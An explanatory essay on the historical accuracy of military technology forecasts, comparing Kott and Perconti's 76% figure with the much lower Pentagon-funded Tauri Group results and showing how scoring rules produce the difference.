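# How accurate expert forecasts of military technology have been, and what their record implies for AI timelines

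## What is a military technology forecast, and how can one be scored?

A military technology forecast predicts when a weapon, sensor, vehicle or other military system will exist, or what it will be able to do. Armed forces, think tanks and intelligence agencies have produced such forecasts regularly since the Second World War. Many of the forecast dates have passed, so researchers have been able to compare some of the forecasts with events. These comparisons yield base rates, which measure how often forecasts of a given kind proved right, or by how much they missed. A base rate is a starting point for judging a new forecast before its date arrives. People want such a starting point for artificial intelligence (AI) forecasts, among others, because many AI forecasts name dates that are still in the future.

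The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines technology forecasting broadly, to include predictions of a technology's invention, timing, performance and rate of spread. Arguments about AI timelines mostly concern timing. A forecast's horizon is the number of years between when it is made and the date it names, and military horizons tend to be long. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory put most business forecasts at one to five years and many military ones at six to thirty. They attribute the difference to the pace of development. A major acquisition programme commonly takes about two decades from concept to first operational use, and the underlying science often takes another ten years or more.

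### Three kinds of forecast

A military technology forecast can be a broad study of future technology, the schedule of an individual weapons programme, or an estimate of when a rival country will have a weapon. Different people produce each kind, and they can be wrong for different reasons.

Panels of scientists, officers or think-tank analysts write the broad studies, usually to help a service decide where to spend its research money. *Harnessing the Genie* (Gorn 1988), an official history, counts five such studies for the US Air Force between 1945 and 1986. In all five, the panels tried to predict scientific trends one to three decades ahead and to suggest weapons that might follow. Such panels rarely have to build what they describe, so a wrong date has few consequences for them. They may also have a stake in the research they recommend. Gorn found that the Air Force's own staff gradually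 replaced independent scientists as authors, and the National Research Council warns forecasters to expect bias in data from sources with an interest in how others read them. Taken alone, that interest would favour optimistic forecasts, which put a technology's arrival too early, over pessimistic ones, which put it too late or rule it out.

The managers building a system set its schedule. The schedule is a plan as well as a prediction, because they can add money or drop features to meet the date. They also need approval to continue, which gives them a reason to present the technology as mature and the schedule as short. Under US law, a major programme cannot pass Milestone B, the gateway to full engineering development, until an official certifies that its technology has worked in a relevant environment. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering's *Technology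 Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023), which sets out this rule, lists organisational culture and bias among the things that can distort a readiness assessment. Programmes with immature technology tend to run late, and GAO (2020), the audit agency of the US Congress, names inadequately developed technology as a source of significant delays. Schedule slip is the delay beyond the date that managers first set.

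Intelligence analysts estimate a rival's weapons from whatever information the rival lets out. *Identifying the Future Threat* (Rothenberg, 1968), an article in the journal of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), described the supply of this information as a "bathtub" curve. Scientists publish freely during early research but stop as the military use becomes clear, and more information appears only when the rival starts tests that others can observe. By then little time remains to respond. Rothenberg compared two ways to fill the gap. Analysts can start from current research and work out which weapons it might make possible, or start from the missions Soviet leaders would want to perform, work out what research those would require, and look for signs of it. The resulting estimate would give a percentage probability that the Soviets had decided to develop a system and a year by which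 they could complete it, but would not cover the decision to deploy it. Rothenberg conceded that past attempts at long-range estimates had been "without any consistent success".

Intelligence analysts probably have an incentive to predict early dates, because warning too late may leave the country without a defence, whereas warning too soon may waste money. In a US Army War College memorandum, *Which Future for the Planner*, Cameron (1973) classed threat studies separately from technological forecasting and observed that threat studies assume the worst about an enemy's intentions.

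These differences limit how much we can infer from one record about another. A schedule concerns a single system that already has a budget and a design. A broad study may concern a device that nobody has decided to build, and an intelligence estimate concerns a decision that other people are trying to hide.

### From Toward New Horizons to Delphi

Systematic forecasting of military technology began in the United States at the end of the Second World War. In September 1944, General Henry Arnold of the Army Air Forces asked the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán to assemble a group of leading scientists and report on the future of air power (Gorn, *Prophecy Fulfilled*, 1994). The National Research Council considers their report, *Toward New Horizons* (1945), arguably the beginning of modern technology forecasting. The Air Force has repeated the exercise about once a decade. The RAND Corporation,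 a research organisation, was founded in the late 1940s to help the Air Force with forecasting and other work.

The Delphi method replaces an expert committee's meeting with a series of questionnaires. RAND's researchers used it because they distrusted ordinary committees, in which a forceful member can sway the rest and people hesitate to abandon an opinion they have stated in public. Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) lists the method's three features: the experts answer anonymously; the organisers send them a summary of the group's answers and ask them to reconsider, usually over several rounds; and the final group answer is a statistic, typically the median. In an early secret exercise, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their final answers from 167 to 360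 (Heise, *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*).

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) used the method on a larger scale, putting four rounds of questions, about two months apart, to 82 respondents in six panels. The panel on future weapons proposed 58 systems and kept 32, after a majority judged the others infeasible, ineffective or both. Military secrecy hampered its work because members who knew about current projects could not speak freely, and the rest did not know what was already under way. Gordon and Helmer thought a classified version would have produced more reliable dates.

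Dalkey found that experts' opinions usually converge from round to round, but experts can converge on a wrong answer. Nobody could check the bomb estimate against an event. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which RAND itself published, Sackman judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

### What counts as arrival

Before scoring a forecast, we have to decide what event would fulfil it. Kott and Perconti distinguish three things a forecaster may be predicting: a component, a complete system in the hands of its users, or a capability, whatever system provides it. "Laser weapons by 2010" could mean a sufficiently powerful laser in a laboratory, a vehicle-mounted laser that has passed its trials, or an army that can reliably shoot down aircraft with lasers.

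The same panel can also change what it means by a date. When Gordon and Helmer asked in their last round for dates of operational readiness, the median for a few weapons was later than in any earlier round. Gordon and Helmer suspected that respondents had previously assumed, without saying so, that someone had already decided to build the weapon.

Engineers describe the stages of development with technology readiness levels (TRLs), a nine-step scale that originated at NASA in the 1970s. GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) recommended wider use of the scale in weapons programmes, and the Pentagon endorsed it in 2001. The levels for hardware are as follows.

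| Level | What developers have achieved |
|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported the basic principles |
| 2 | Formulated a concept or application, still speculative |
| 3 | Supported the critical function with analysis and laboratory experiments |
| 4 | Made the basic components work together in a laboratory |
| 5 | Made them work in a realistic simulated environment |
| 6 | Demonstrated a representative prototype in a relevant environment |
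| 7 | Demonstrated a near-final prototype in an operational environment, such as an aircraft in flight |
| 8 | Completed the actual system and qualified it through tests |
| 9 | Proved the actual system in operations |

The levels are less objective than they look. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering admits that the definitions often do not fit real cases, and that "environment" is perhaps the hardest term to interpret. For example, a few demonstrations in favourable conditions are not enough for level 6, so assessors must judge whether the tests represented the conditions the equipment will meet.

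Readiness also differs from fielding, which means delivering a working system to military units in useful numbers. The *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026) from MITRE, a non-profit that advises the US government, treats technology as one of five conditions for adoption. The other four are that industry can manufacture the system at a tolerable cost, procurement officials commit to it, a funded requirement exists, and soldiers are willing and able to use it. A device can stay at readiness level 8 for years because one of the other conditions is not met.

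Kott and Perconti chose level 8 as their test of arrival because, they argued, fielding often waits for a military need, and proof in operations depends on politics as well as engineering. They also accepted a system that was on sale commercially or in experimental use in any technologically developed country. This test suits a question about technical progress, but it is lenient towards a forecast that armies would be fighting with the system by a given date. A planner who needs to know what soldiers will carry should prefer a test based on fielding.

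### Scoring a date

By-date scoring, the simplest rule, counts a forecast as right if the technology exists by the named date, however early it came. Kott and Perconti used this rule. Window scoring requires the technology to arrive close to the named date. Fye and colleagues, whose 2013 assessment Kott and Perconti summarise, allowed 30% of the forecast horizon on either side. Signed error is the actual year minus the forecast year, rather than a verdict of right or wrong. It is positive if the technology came late and negative if it came early.

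A hypothetical case shows how far the rules can diverge. Suppose that in 1990 an expert forecasts a robotic scout vehicle for 2010. Allowing an error of 30% of the 20-year horizon, or 6 years either way, gives a window from 2004 to 2016. A complete prototype passes its qualification tests in 2002, before the window, and the army fields the vehicle in 2014, within it.

| Event taken as arrival | By-date scoring | 30% window | Signed error |
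|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2002 | Right | Miss | −8 years |
| Fielding, 2014 | Wrong | Hit | +4 years |

The same forecast about the same vehicle can be scored as right or wrong, and as optimistic or pessimistic, depending on choices the scorer makes afterwards. Neither rule is always stricter. By-date scoring counts a forecast as correct if the technology arrives by the predicted date, however early, and as wrong if it arrives any later. This cannot reveal pessimism, and experts can raise their scores just by naming later dates. Under window scoring, a forecast is wrong if the technology arrives much earlier or much later than predicted, but a small delay is allowed. The window also widens with the forecast's horizon, from 18 months either side of the predicted date for a five-year forecast to nine years either side for a thirty-year one.

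Signed error keeps the most information, but it cannot be calculated for a technology that still has not arrived, because there is no actual year to compare with the forecast. If scorers leave such cases out, the average covers only technologies that eventually arrived and makes experts look less optimistic than they were. A vehicle forecast for 2010 and still absent in 2026 is at least 16 years late, and a fair tally has to include it in some form.

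Vague wording also makes forecasts hard to score, since forecasters seldom specify every function of the system they imagine. Kott and Perconti let their assessors give partial credit, from 0 for a statement that was not at all true to 1 for one that was entirely true. This keeps a mostly correct forecast from being marked wrong, but it leaves more to the assessor's judgement.

### Probabilities, baselines and missed technologies

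Many forecasts carry a probability, and the relevant test for these is calibration, or how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an expert gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred developments, about seventy should occur. Gordon and Helmer collected forecasts that allow such a test. They asked some respondents how likely each development was in successive periods, worked out the year by which each person thought it had an even chance, and reported the median and quartiles of those years. The median for reliable weather forecasts was 1975, and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988. This spread measures how much the experts disagreed about the even-chance year, not the probability they gave to arrival between 1972 and 1988.

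Even perfectly calibrated experts who give even-chance dates will score only about 50% under by-date scoring, because about half of the developments will arrive by their dates. Scorers can also discard the probabilities altogether. Kott and Perconti turned statements of the form "X may be possible by 2020 if research succeeds" into plain assertions that X would be available by 2020. These are easier to assess, but scorers can no longer use them to judge whether the original forecasters had the right degree of confidence.

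The percentage of forecasts that were right should also be compared with a naive baseline, a simple rule such as "little will change" that anyone could apply without expertise. Suppose a list has thirty possible weapons, and ten of them arrive by the forecast date. Someone who predicted that none would arrive is right about twenty, or 67%. A panel that studied the list for a year and got eighteen right scores 60%, which is worse than the baseline even though it may sound respectable.

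Forecasts can also change the events they describe. A prediction that a weapon is feasible may attract the money that makes it feasible, and Cameron remarked that a warning may be most successful when people act on it and it fails to come true. The National Research Council therefore prefers to judge a forecast by whether it led to better decisions. That is reasonable for a planner, but better decisions are hard to measure, and this approach gives no error rate to apply to a new forecast.

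The largest omission in most scoring is missed technologies, those that arrived without being predicted. Suppose a study lists ten technologies and eight of them appear, along with thirty important ones it never mentioned. Its accuracy is 80%, but it listed only eight of the thirty-eight technologies that arrived, about 21%. Gordon and Helmer said that their method could not be expected to uncover unexpected breakthroughs. Kott and Perconti did not count missed technologies either, but they considered them as serious as false predictions, because a country that fails to anticipate a critical weapon may first learn of it from an adversary.

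## How many of the 1990s forecasts for 2020 came true?

About three-quarters of the forecasts came true, according to Kott and Perconti. They collected 81 forecasts of land-warfare technology that American writers published between 1991 and 2000, and asked ten US Army scientists to judge whether each had come true. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. That is high for predictions made 20 to 30 years ahead, and far above the 14% that Fye and colleagues reported for forecasts made 11 or more years ahead. How strong this evidence is depends on which forecasts were included and what the judges accepted as success.

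### The 81 statements

Many writers speculated about future war after the Soviet Union collapsed, and an unusual number chose 2020 as their date. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, guessed that they liked the sound of "2020 Vision". He and Perconti searched for such works and discarded those with too little technical detail or no clear date. For example, they left out Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (1992) because it gave no time horizon, although they thought it prescient.

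Five sources remained. *Technological Change and the Future of Warfare* (2000), in which the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon examined the scientific basis of each technology, supplied 33 statements. A 1996 magazine article by Newman, which gathered forecasts from other open sources, supplied 20. A report by Vickers for a Washington think tank supplied 16, and the Army After Next project, run by US Army officers under Scales, supplied 14. The other 12 came from *The War in 2020* (1991), an adventure novel Ralph Peters wrote while he was an Army intelligence officer. The numbers add up to more than 81 because Kott and Perconti merged similar statements from different sources.

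They also excluded many forecasts. They dropped those about strictly naval or airborne technologies because they and their judges had expertise mainly in ground warfare. They also dropped forecasts about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, statements too vague to assess (such as a "growing role of information"), and anything too sensitive to check in open literature. They then shortened the remaining statements and removed any "if" clauses.

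### The judging

The judges were senior civilian scientists employed by the US Army, all with doctorates and 20 to 30 years of experience. Each worked independently and could skip statements outside their field. Four to ten judges assessed each statement, about eight on average, for a total of 637 assessments.

The judges had to decide whether each technology had reached readiness level 8, gone on sale or entered experimental use by 2020. They mostly gave marks of 0 or 1, but they could also give partial credit of roughly a quarter, a half or three-quarters. Seven of nine judges gave full marks to the forecast that armies would use a robotic ground vehicle as a scout, and the other two gave 0.7 and 0.3. Six of seven gave 0.5 to the forecast that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors, and one gave 0. The US Marine Corps had been flying a tilt-rotor transport, the V-22 Osprey, for a decade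 by then, so the judges were presumably unsure whether a transport counts as a combat aircraft.

Where judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view rather than an average, giving extra weight to the judges they considered most knowledgeable and to unambiguous published evidence. The final marks therefore depend partly on Kott and Perconti's judgement, although they note that the marks did not always match their personal opinions.

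### Three scores

Kott and Perconti give three figures for overall accuracy, and each measures something different.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 0.76 | Average of the final marks for all 81 statements |
| 81% | Share of statements (66 of 81) with a mark of 0.5 or more |
| 89% | Share of statements (72 of 81) pointing to a line of research that had advanced and was still active |

The 81% figure is generous because it counts half-true forecasts as successes. Seven statements scored 0.5, and counting them as failures lowers the share to 59 of 81, or 73%. Ten of the 81 final marks were fractions, including those seven, so between 56 and 59 statements, or around 70%, were judged entirely true.

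The 89% is a much weaker measure than accuracy, because a forecast could pass even if the system did not exist. A technology that is always twenty years away would pass for as long as someone kept paying for the research. A budget decision can also change the result. The US Navy was still developing an electromagnetic gun when the paper came out in 2018, but cancelled the programme in 2021, after about fifteen years and $500 million, according to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*. Kott and Perconti also made this count themselves, without the ten judges. Kott was chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory and Perconti was its director, so the research they judged promising was of a kind that their own institution carried out. The 0.76 is the figure to use for whether a forecast technology will exist by its date.

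### Information and physical technologies

Accuracy varied a great deal between kinds of technology. Kott and Perconti sorted the statements into seven categories, with the following results.

| Category | Example of a forecast | Statements | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line-of-sight weapons | A soldier will carry a miniature precision weapon that can destroy a tank | 9 | 0.50 |
| Platforms | An exoskeleton will serve as armour and transport | 19 | 0.66 |
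| Protection | A system will defend a theatre of war against missiles | 3 | 0.67 |
| Non-line-of-sight weapons | Swarms of armed drones will destroy many ground targets | 12 | 0.75 |
| Command and control | Commanders will direct attacks by clicking on icons | 16 | 0.81 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | A drone will jam enemy signals | 8 | 0.94 |
| Sensing and information collection | Radar will see through a jungle canopy | 14 | 0.95 |

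The last three categories mostly concern gathering, processing or disrupting information, and the first four mostly concern moving, hitting or protecting things. When Kott and Perconti combined them, the 38 information statements averaged 0.87 and the 43 physical ones 0.65. (The category averages in the table imply 0.89 for the information group, a small discrepancy that does not affect the argument.)

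To test whether chance could explain the gap, they classed each mark as a hit or a miss. If marks of 0.5 or higher count as hits, the information group has 36 hits out of 38 and the physical group 30 out of 43. If the two groups were equally easy to forecast, a difference at least that large would turn up about 0.4% of the time (P = 0.0044). If only marks above 0.5 count as hits, the counts are 32 of 38 and 27 of 43, and the probability rises to 3.5% (P = 0.035), still below the conventional 5% threshold.

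These tests treat the statements as independent, but many are not. At least 14 of the 81 mention drones, as scouts, jammers, bombers, radio relays or carriers of laser designators. A writer in the 1990s who correctly expected drones to spread would have got most of these right. The list therefore contains fewer than 81 independent forecasts, and the uncertainty is larger than the P values imply.

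The boundary between the groups is also imprecise, because the information group includes four weapons that attack equipment with radio-frequency energy, microwaves or electromagnetic pulses, which is a physical effect by most definitions. The whole cyber and electronic category scored 0.94, so all four must have scored well, and moving them to the physical group would only shrink the gap from about 0.24 to about 0.2 on the category averages.

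Kott and Perconti also cite independent evidence for the split, a study by Albright (2002) of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, against less than half in every other field. Because two sets of forecasters, working three decades apart, both did better on information technology, the gap is a more reliable finding than the overall average, which depends heavily on how many statements of each kind were on the list. A list with the same accuracy in each group but three physical statements for every information one would have scored about 0.71.

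### Forecasts that contradict each other

The paper's appendix lists all 81 statements, and some contradict each other. O'Hanlon predicted that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms, while Peters and Newman predicted that a combat aircraft would carry a laser capable of destroying another aircraft. Peters also expected an electromagnetic gun on a flying gunship, whereas O'Hanlon expected none on the ground or in the air.

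If the judges marked consistently, each of these pairs could score at most one point out of two. A pair could also score zero, since a laser mounted on a truck would refute O'Hanlon without proving Peters right. All four statements are among the nine in the line-of-sight category, so that category's average could be at most 0.78.

But the effect on the published figures is small. Kott and Perconti do not give the final mark for each statement, but if each pair earned one point, leaving out both pairs would raise the overall average by just over 0.01 and the physical average from 0.65 to 0.67. The five remaining line-of-sight statements would still average 0.50, so the contradictions do not explain why that category did so badly.

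The 76% success rate is for the combined list of forecasts, so it does not show which of the five writers to trust. Someone who read all five sources in 2000 would have found one forecast that aircraft would carry laser weapons and another that they would not, and knowing the overall rate would not have helped them choose. In the United States, O'Hanlon's forecasts proved more accurate on both lasers and electromagnetic guns. The Navy gave up on its electromagnetic gun, and *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* reports that the country had still not fully deployed a laser or any other directed-energy weapon. Kott and Perconti chose not to compare the writers, partly because a novelist writes to entertain and partly because they had set aside O'Hanlon's long discussions of his uncertainties. O'Hanlon has since graded his own forecasts.

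### Is 76% too high or too low?

Some of the study's choices probably made the forecasts look less accurate than they were. Removing an "if" from a forecast turns a cautious statement into a firm one, which is more likely to be wrong. The judges also scored the forecasts at least two years before 2020, and some of the Army After Next forecasts were for 2025, so a few technologies may have arrived by their forecast date but after the judging.

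More of the choices favoured the forecasters. The test of whether a technology had arrived was lenient because it did not require the technology to be fielded. The judges worked for the Army, which funds research of this kind, and had some reason to want long-range forecasts to look useful. There is no evidence that this affected their marks, but a panel with no connection to military research would have been more convincing.

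By-date scoring also made the errors look mostly optimistic, because it hides nearly all pessimism. The paper gives no arrival dates, so signed errors can't be calculated instead. Only five statements, all O'Hanlon's, predicted that something would be absent or unchanged in 2020, and only these could fail by being too pessimistic. Fifteen statements scored below 0.5, so at least ten of them must have been optimistic forecasts of things that had not arrived. This count doesn't show that the writers were mainly too optimistic, because the method could detect almost no errors of pessimism.

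Some of the forecasts were also very easy. "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield" was a safe prediction in 2000. Another forecast was that satellites and aircraft such as JSTARS, an American radar plane, would track enemy forces, which JSTARS had already done in the 1991 Gulf War. Peters predicted in 1991 that drones would serve as scouts, but Israel had already used them that way over Lebanon in 1982. Under by-date scoring, forecasts of technology that already exists count as successes.

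Without a baseline, nobody can say how much such statements raised the average. Muehlhauser (2019) makes this objection in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He looked for studies that had checked large collections of forecasts of ten years or more, to learn how far to rely on such forecasts. He found only a few, including Kott and Perconti's, and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of them. He also objected that forecasters rarely said how confident they were and often had little incentive to be accurate. These two problems also apply here, and with the qualifiers removed we cannot tell whether a score of 76% shows overconfidence or underconfidence.

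The score also leaves out technologies that the forecasters failed to predict. Kott and Perconti excluded ships, most aircraft and nuclear weapons, so the result may not hold for those fields, some of which have the longest and most expensive development programmes. The study supports the narrower conclusion that when informed American writers of the 1990s described a specific land-warfare technology and expected it by 2020, a working version usually existed somewhere by about then, especially if the technology dealt with information.

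### Should armed forces rely on such forecasts?

Kott and Perconti (2025) draw a stronger conclusion in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, a paper for the NATO Defense College, the alliance's staff college in Rome. They describe the accuracy of these forecasts as "respectably high, 76% or better", depending on the definition of an accurate forecast, and argue that long-term forecasts can guide NATO's decisions about research and development. "Or better" is a little too favourable, since 73% of the statements scored above one half.

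Kott had made the practical case at greater length in 2019. Because weapons take so long to develop, whoever approves the research is relying on a forecast, even if no one has written it down. He wanted armed forces to forecast continuously instead of commissioning occasional studies, to use historical data and documented methods, and to learn from their mistakes. He thought this would reduce the number of failed programmes.

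Kott's example was Future Combat Systems, the US Army's attempt to link lighter armoured vehicles, robots and sensors in a single network. The Army cancelled it after spending at least $19 billion. Kott argued that forecasters should have seen in the 1990s that the technology was decades away, but the 81 statements suggest that this would have been harder than he implies. The Army After Next project predicted ground vehicles made of advanced lightweight materials with much greater firepower and speed, while O'Hanlon predicted that tanks would be no lighter than before, so a planner could have found support for either view. Knowing the gap between information and physical technologies might have helped more, by giving planners a reason to expect the network and sensors sooner than the vehicles, but nobody had yet measured that gap for military forecasts.

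Kott also argued that performance can be easier to forecast than the appearance of new devices. He compared weapons used between 1300 and 2015, from archers to tanks, by the maximum kinetic energy that each could direct at a target per unit of time and per unit of its own mass. This measure doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years afterwards. If the trend continues, planners could use it to estimate a plausible range for future weapons, though Kott acknowledged a fair amount of scatter around the curve. However, fitting a curve to known results is easier than predicting the next point. Someone who extrapolated the trend in 1820 would have missed the faster growth that began in the 1830s.

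*Betting on blue* (Connable, 2026), published a year later in the same NATO series, is more sceptical. Connable argues that good decisions about which weapons to buy require an evidence-based forecasting method, and that the evidence for land warfare is inadequate. He runs a non-profit called the Battle Research Group, thinks better data and methods are readily available, and offers his own Ground Combat Database as an example of what long-run case data can show.

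Connable's argument builds on his book *Ground Combat* (2025), which examines 423 coded cases of fighting between 2003 and 2022. Antonio Salinas reviewed the book for the Modern War Institute at West Point. By his account, Connable found that ground combat has evolved unevenly since the Second World War, without a true revolution, and that terrain, fear and confusion still shape it despite far better sensors and weapons. Salinas recalls that General William Westmoreland predicted in the late 1960s that armies would soon use data links and computers to locate, track and target the enemy almost instantly. Salinas writes that the equipment has advanced, but the kind of battle Westmoreland predicted has not arrived.

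Several of the 81 statements describe almost the same vision. Newman's article predicted that a commander would see every enemy platform on a screen and order attacks by clicking on icons. Statements about command and control averaged 0.81, because the judges asked only whether such systems existed and worked in tests. Connable asks whether they changed the fighting. Both results can be correct, and a planner needs both, since an army can buy a working system on the strength of an accurate technology forecast and still win few battles. Kott and Perconti left out their sources' predictions about how armies would fight, though they remarked that many looked exceptionally prescient. Connable's findings are a reason to doubt that impression until someone scores those predictions.

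Connable's evidence also has gaps, especially on the newest technology. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *Ground Combat* notes that he acknowledged some subjectivity in his work was unavoidable. He also found few detailed reports of how armies had used drones, and thought it unlikely that any intelligence agency had accurate and representative data on them.

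## Why did a Pentagon-funded study find far lower accuracy?

The main reason is that the study used a harder test. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as correct only if the predicted event happened close to the named date. Kott and Perconti gave a forecast credit if a working version of the technology existed by that date. The two teams also used different sources and defined arrival differently.

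Fye and colleagues' paper came out of a 2011 project in which the Tauri Group, a consulting firm, checked about 300 technology forecasts for the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The Pentagon wanted a baseline to compare new forecasting methods against, according to New Space Economy, a trade news site. The firm then did a larger version of the project, and Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, reported the results in 2012. The site reports that analysts for the second project read 300 documents, extracted 2,279 forecasts, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess and verified 1,055.

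The firm, by then renamed Bryce Space and Technology, did a third study, this time for Open Philanthropy. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) looked only at forecasts made ten or more years ahead, most of them on civilian subjects. It used the methods of the Pentagon studies, with some refinements, and describes them in detail.

### How the analysts scored a forecast

The analysts counted a statement as a forecast only if it gave a date or period, was based on an identifiable method and was specific enough to test. They used a dictionary to turn vague words into numbers, so that "soon" meant one to five years and "significant" growth meant more than 15%. They treated "will" and "likely" as predictions that the event would happen, and excluded statements with "may" or "could". They also excluded any forecast so recent that its event could still happen in time to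 count as a success.

Researchers then tried to establish whether each predicted event had happened and in what year, normally using at least two independent sources, and a senior analyst checked their work. In both the 2012 and 2018 studies, they could do so for only a little over half of the assessable forecasts. Those forecasts may be more accurate than the rest, because events that happened are usually better documented than events that did not.

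The analysts counted a forecast as successful if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the named date. They also read "by 2000" as "in 2000", so a 1980 forecast that a device would exist by 2000 failed if the device appeared in 1990, even though the forecast was true.

### The effect of horizon and method

Kott and Perconti report that, under these rules, about 38–39% of Fye and colleagues' forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% at eleven years or more. The real decline is steeper, because the window widens with the horizon.

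How far ahead the forecasts looked cannot explain why Kott and Perconti's figure is so much higher. Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts that looked more than 20 years ahead as outliers, so their 14% applies to forecasts made 11 to 20 years ahead. Kott and Perconti's forecasts looked 20 to 30 years ahead, so they should have been less accurate if accuracy falls with distance.

Fye and colleagues tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy, including the maturity and complexity of the technology, the country the forecast came from and the type of publication. Only the forecasting method and how far ahead the forecast looked had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones, such as asking experts.

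### The 2018 study

Mullins took forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including United Nations projections, two NASA studies and the RAND report by Gordon and Helmer. Of 435 validated forecasts, 152 (35%) succeeded. Technology forecasts did about as well as the rest, with 47 successes out of 128 (37%). Demographic forecasts had the highest success rate, at 41%, and economic forecasts the lowest, at 18%.

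The technology result is more than double the Pentagon study's 14%, although the same firm used the same window. The choice of documents is a likely explanation. Open Philanthropy picked documents whose authors seemed to have made a serious effort and to understand how hard long-range forecasting is. In the two NASA studies, 34 of 65 validated forecasts succeeded. If Mullins classed all 65 as technology, only 13 of the other 63 technology forecasts succeeded, or 21%.

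Mullins found no significant difference in success rate between horizons. The rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. But a ten-year forecast counted as a success if it was within three years of the correct date, while a thirty-year forecast was allowed nine years either way. The result suggests that errors grew roughly in proportion to the horizon, which is less reassuring than equal accuracy.

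Mullins's own model of a random guess supports the same point. It assumes that the event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, a span chosen to cover the longest forecast and the largest error in the sample. By luck alone, a ten-year forecast would succeed 7 times in 59 (12%) and a thirty-year forecast 19 times in 59 (32%). Actual ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well as luck, while forecasts of more than 20 years did only slightly better than luck. The 59-year span is arbitrary, and Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, did not find the model convincing. But any guess spread evenly over a fixed period would succeed more often at long horizons.

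Averaged over all horizons, the random guess succeeds 21% of the time. Mullins concluded that every method beat it, but expert forecasts scored below it. The statistical test does not support the conclusion either, because it could only show that a method was worse than guessing, not that it was better.

The table gives the results for the five methods with more than eight forecasts, after Mullins removed 12 forecasts with errors of more than 23 years. The last two columns cover only forecasts whose events had happened.

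| Method | Forecasts | Succeeded | Event had happened | Average size of error | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking experts | 58 | 17% | 33% | 10.1 years | −6.3 years |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% | 6.7 years | −0.8 years |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% | 5.0 years | −1.4 years |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 42% | 69% | 7.3 years | −0.4 years |
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 49% | 67% | 5.4 years | +0.6 years |

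The gap in accuracy between quantitative trends and experts is far too large to be luck (P = 0.0001), but it may have little to do with method. All but one of the expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer, who asked their panels to imagine new inventions and weapons. About half of the quantitative forecasts came from a United Nations study of urban and rural population, which is easier to forecast because it changes slowly and most of the people who will be alive in 20 years have already been born. A fair comparison would use both methods to forecast the same events.

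### Whether and when

Forecasters can be right that something will happen and wrong about the date. Fye and colleagues assessed events and timing separately. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether an event will occur, since experts had produced the most forecasts whose events eventually happened, and that quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

This is plausible, because an engineer may know that a device is feasible and that several laboratories are working on it, but the date also depends on budgets and on decisions that nobody has yet made. For example, the State of AI Report, an annual review by an investor in AI companies, predicted in 2023 that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. The report marked the forecast as a miss when the year was up, but someone did spend that much later.

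However, the 2018 results suggest that experts are worse than quantitative methods at predicting whether something will happen. Only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts (33%) had come true at any date, compared with 52 of the 78 quantitative ones (67%). Experts did worst on both whether and when. The earlier objection applies here too, since Gordon and Helmer's panels were predicting much stranger things than the United Nations was. Fye and colleagues' finding is weak for a different reason. They report the number of forecasts that came true rather than the share, and a method that supplies more forecasts will tend to supply more that come true. The distinction between whether and when is useful, but there is little evidence that experts are especially good at predicting whether something will happen.

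### From 76% to 14%

The same set of forecasts can score very high or very low, depending on the scoring method. Suppose that in 1995 someone predicts that armies will be using each of ten devices by 2015. The horizon is 20 years, so the 30% window runs from 2009 to 2021. Two scorers check the forecasts at the end of 2026. One follows Kott and Perconti and asks whether a working version of each device had passed its tests anywhere by 2015. The other follows the Tauri Group and asks whether the predicted event, use by armies, happened within the window.

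| Device | Working version | In use by armies | Working version by 2015 | In use 2009–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1992 | 2003 | Right | Miss |
| B | 1996 | 2006 | Right | Miss |
| C | 1998 | 2008 | Right | Miss |
| D | 2003 | 2016 | Right | Hit |
| E | 2005 | 2023 | Right | Miss |
| F | 2007 | 2024 | Right | Miss |
| G | 2010 | 2025 | Right | Miss |
| H | 2014 | Not yet | Right | Miss |
| I | Not yet | Not yet | Wrong | Miss |
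| J | Not yet | Not yet | Wrong | Miss |

The first scorer reports 80% and the second 10%. Neither has made a mistake, and they agree on every date in the table.

The two scorers count different events and apply different timing rules, and either difference alone would remove most of the apparent accuracy. If the first scorer still counted a working version but required it to appear between 2009 and 2021, only G and H would pass, and the score would drop from 80% to 20%. If the same scorer kept the 2015 deadline but required use by armies, only A, B and C would pass, and the score would be 30%.

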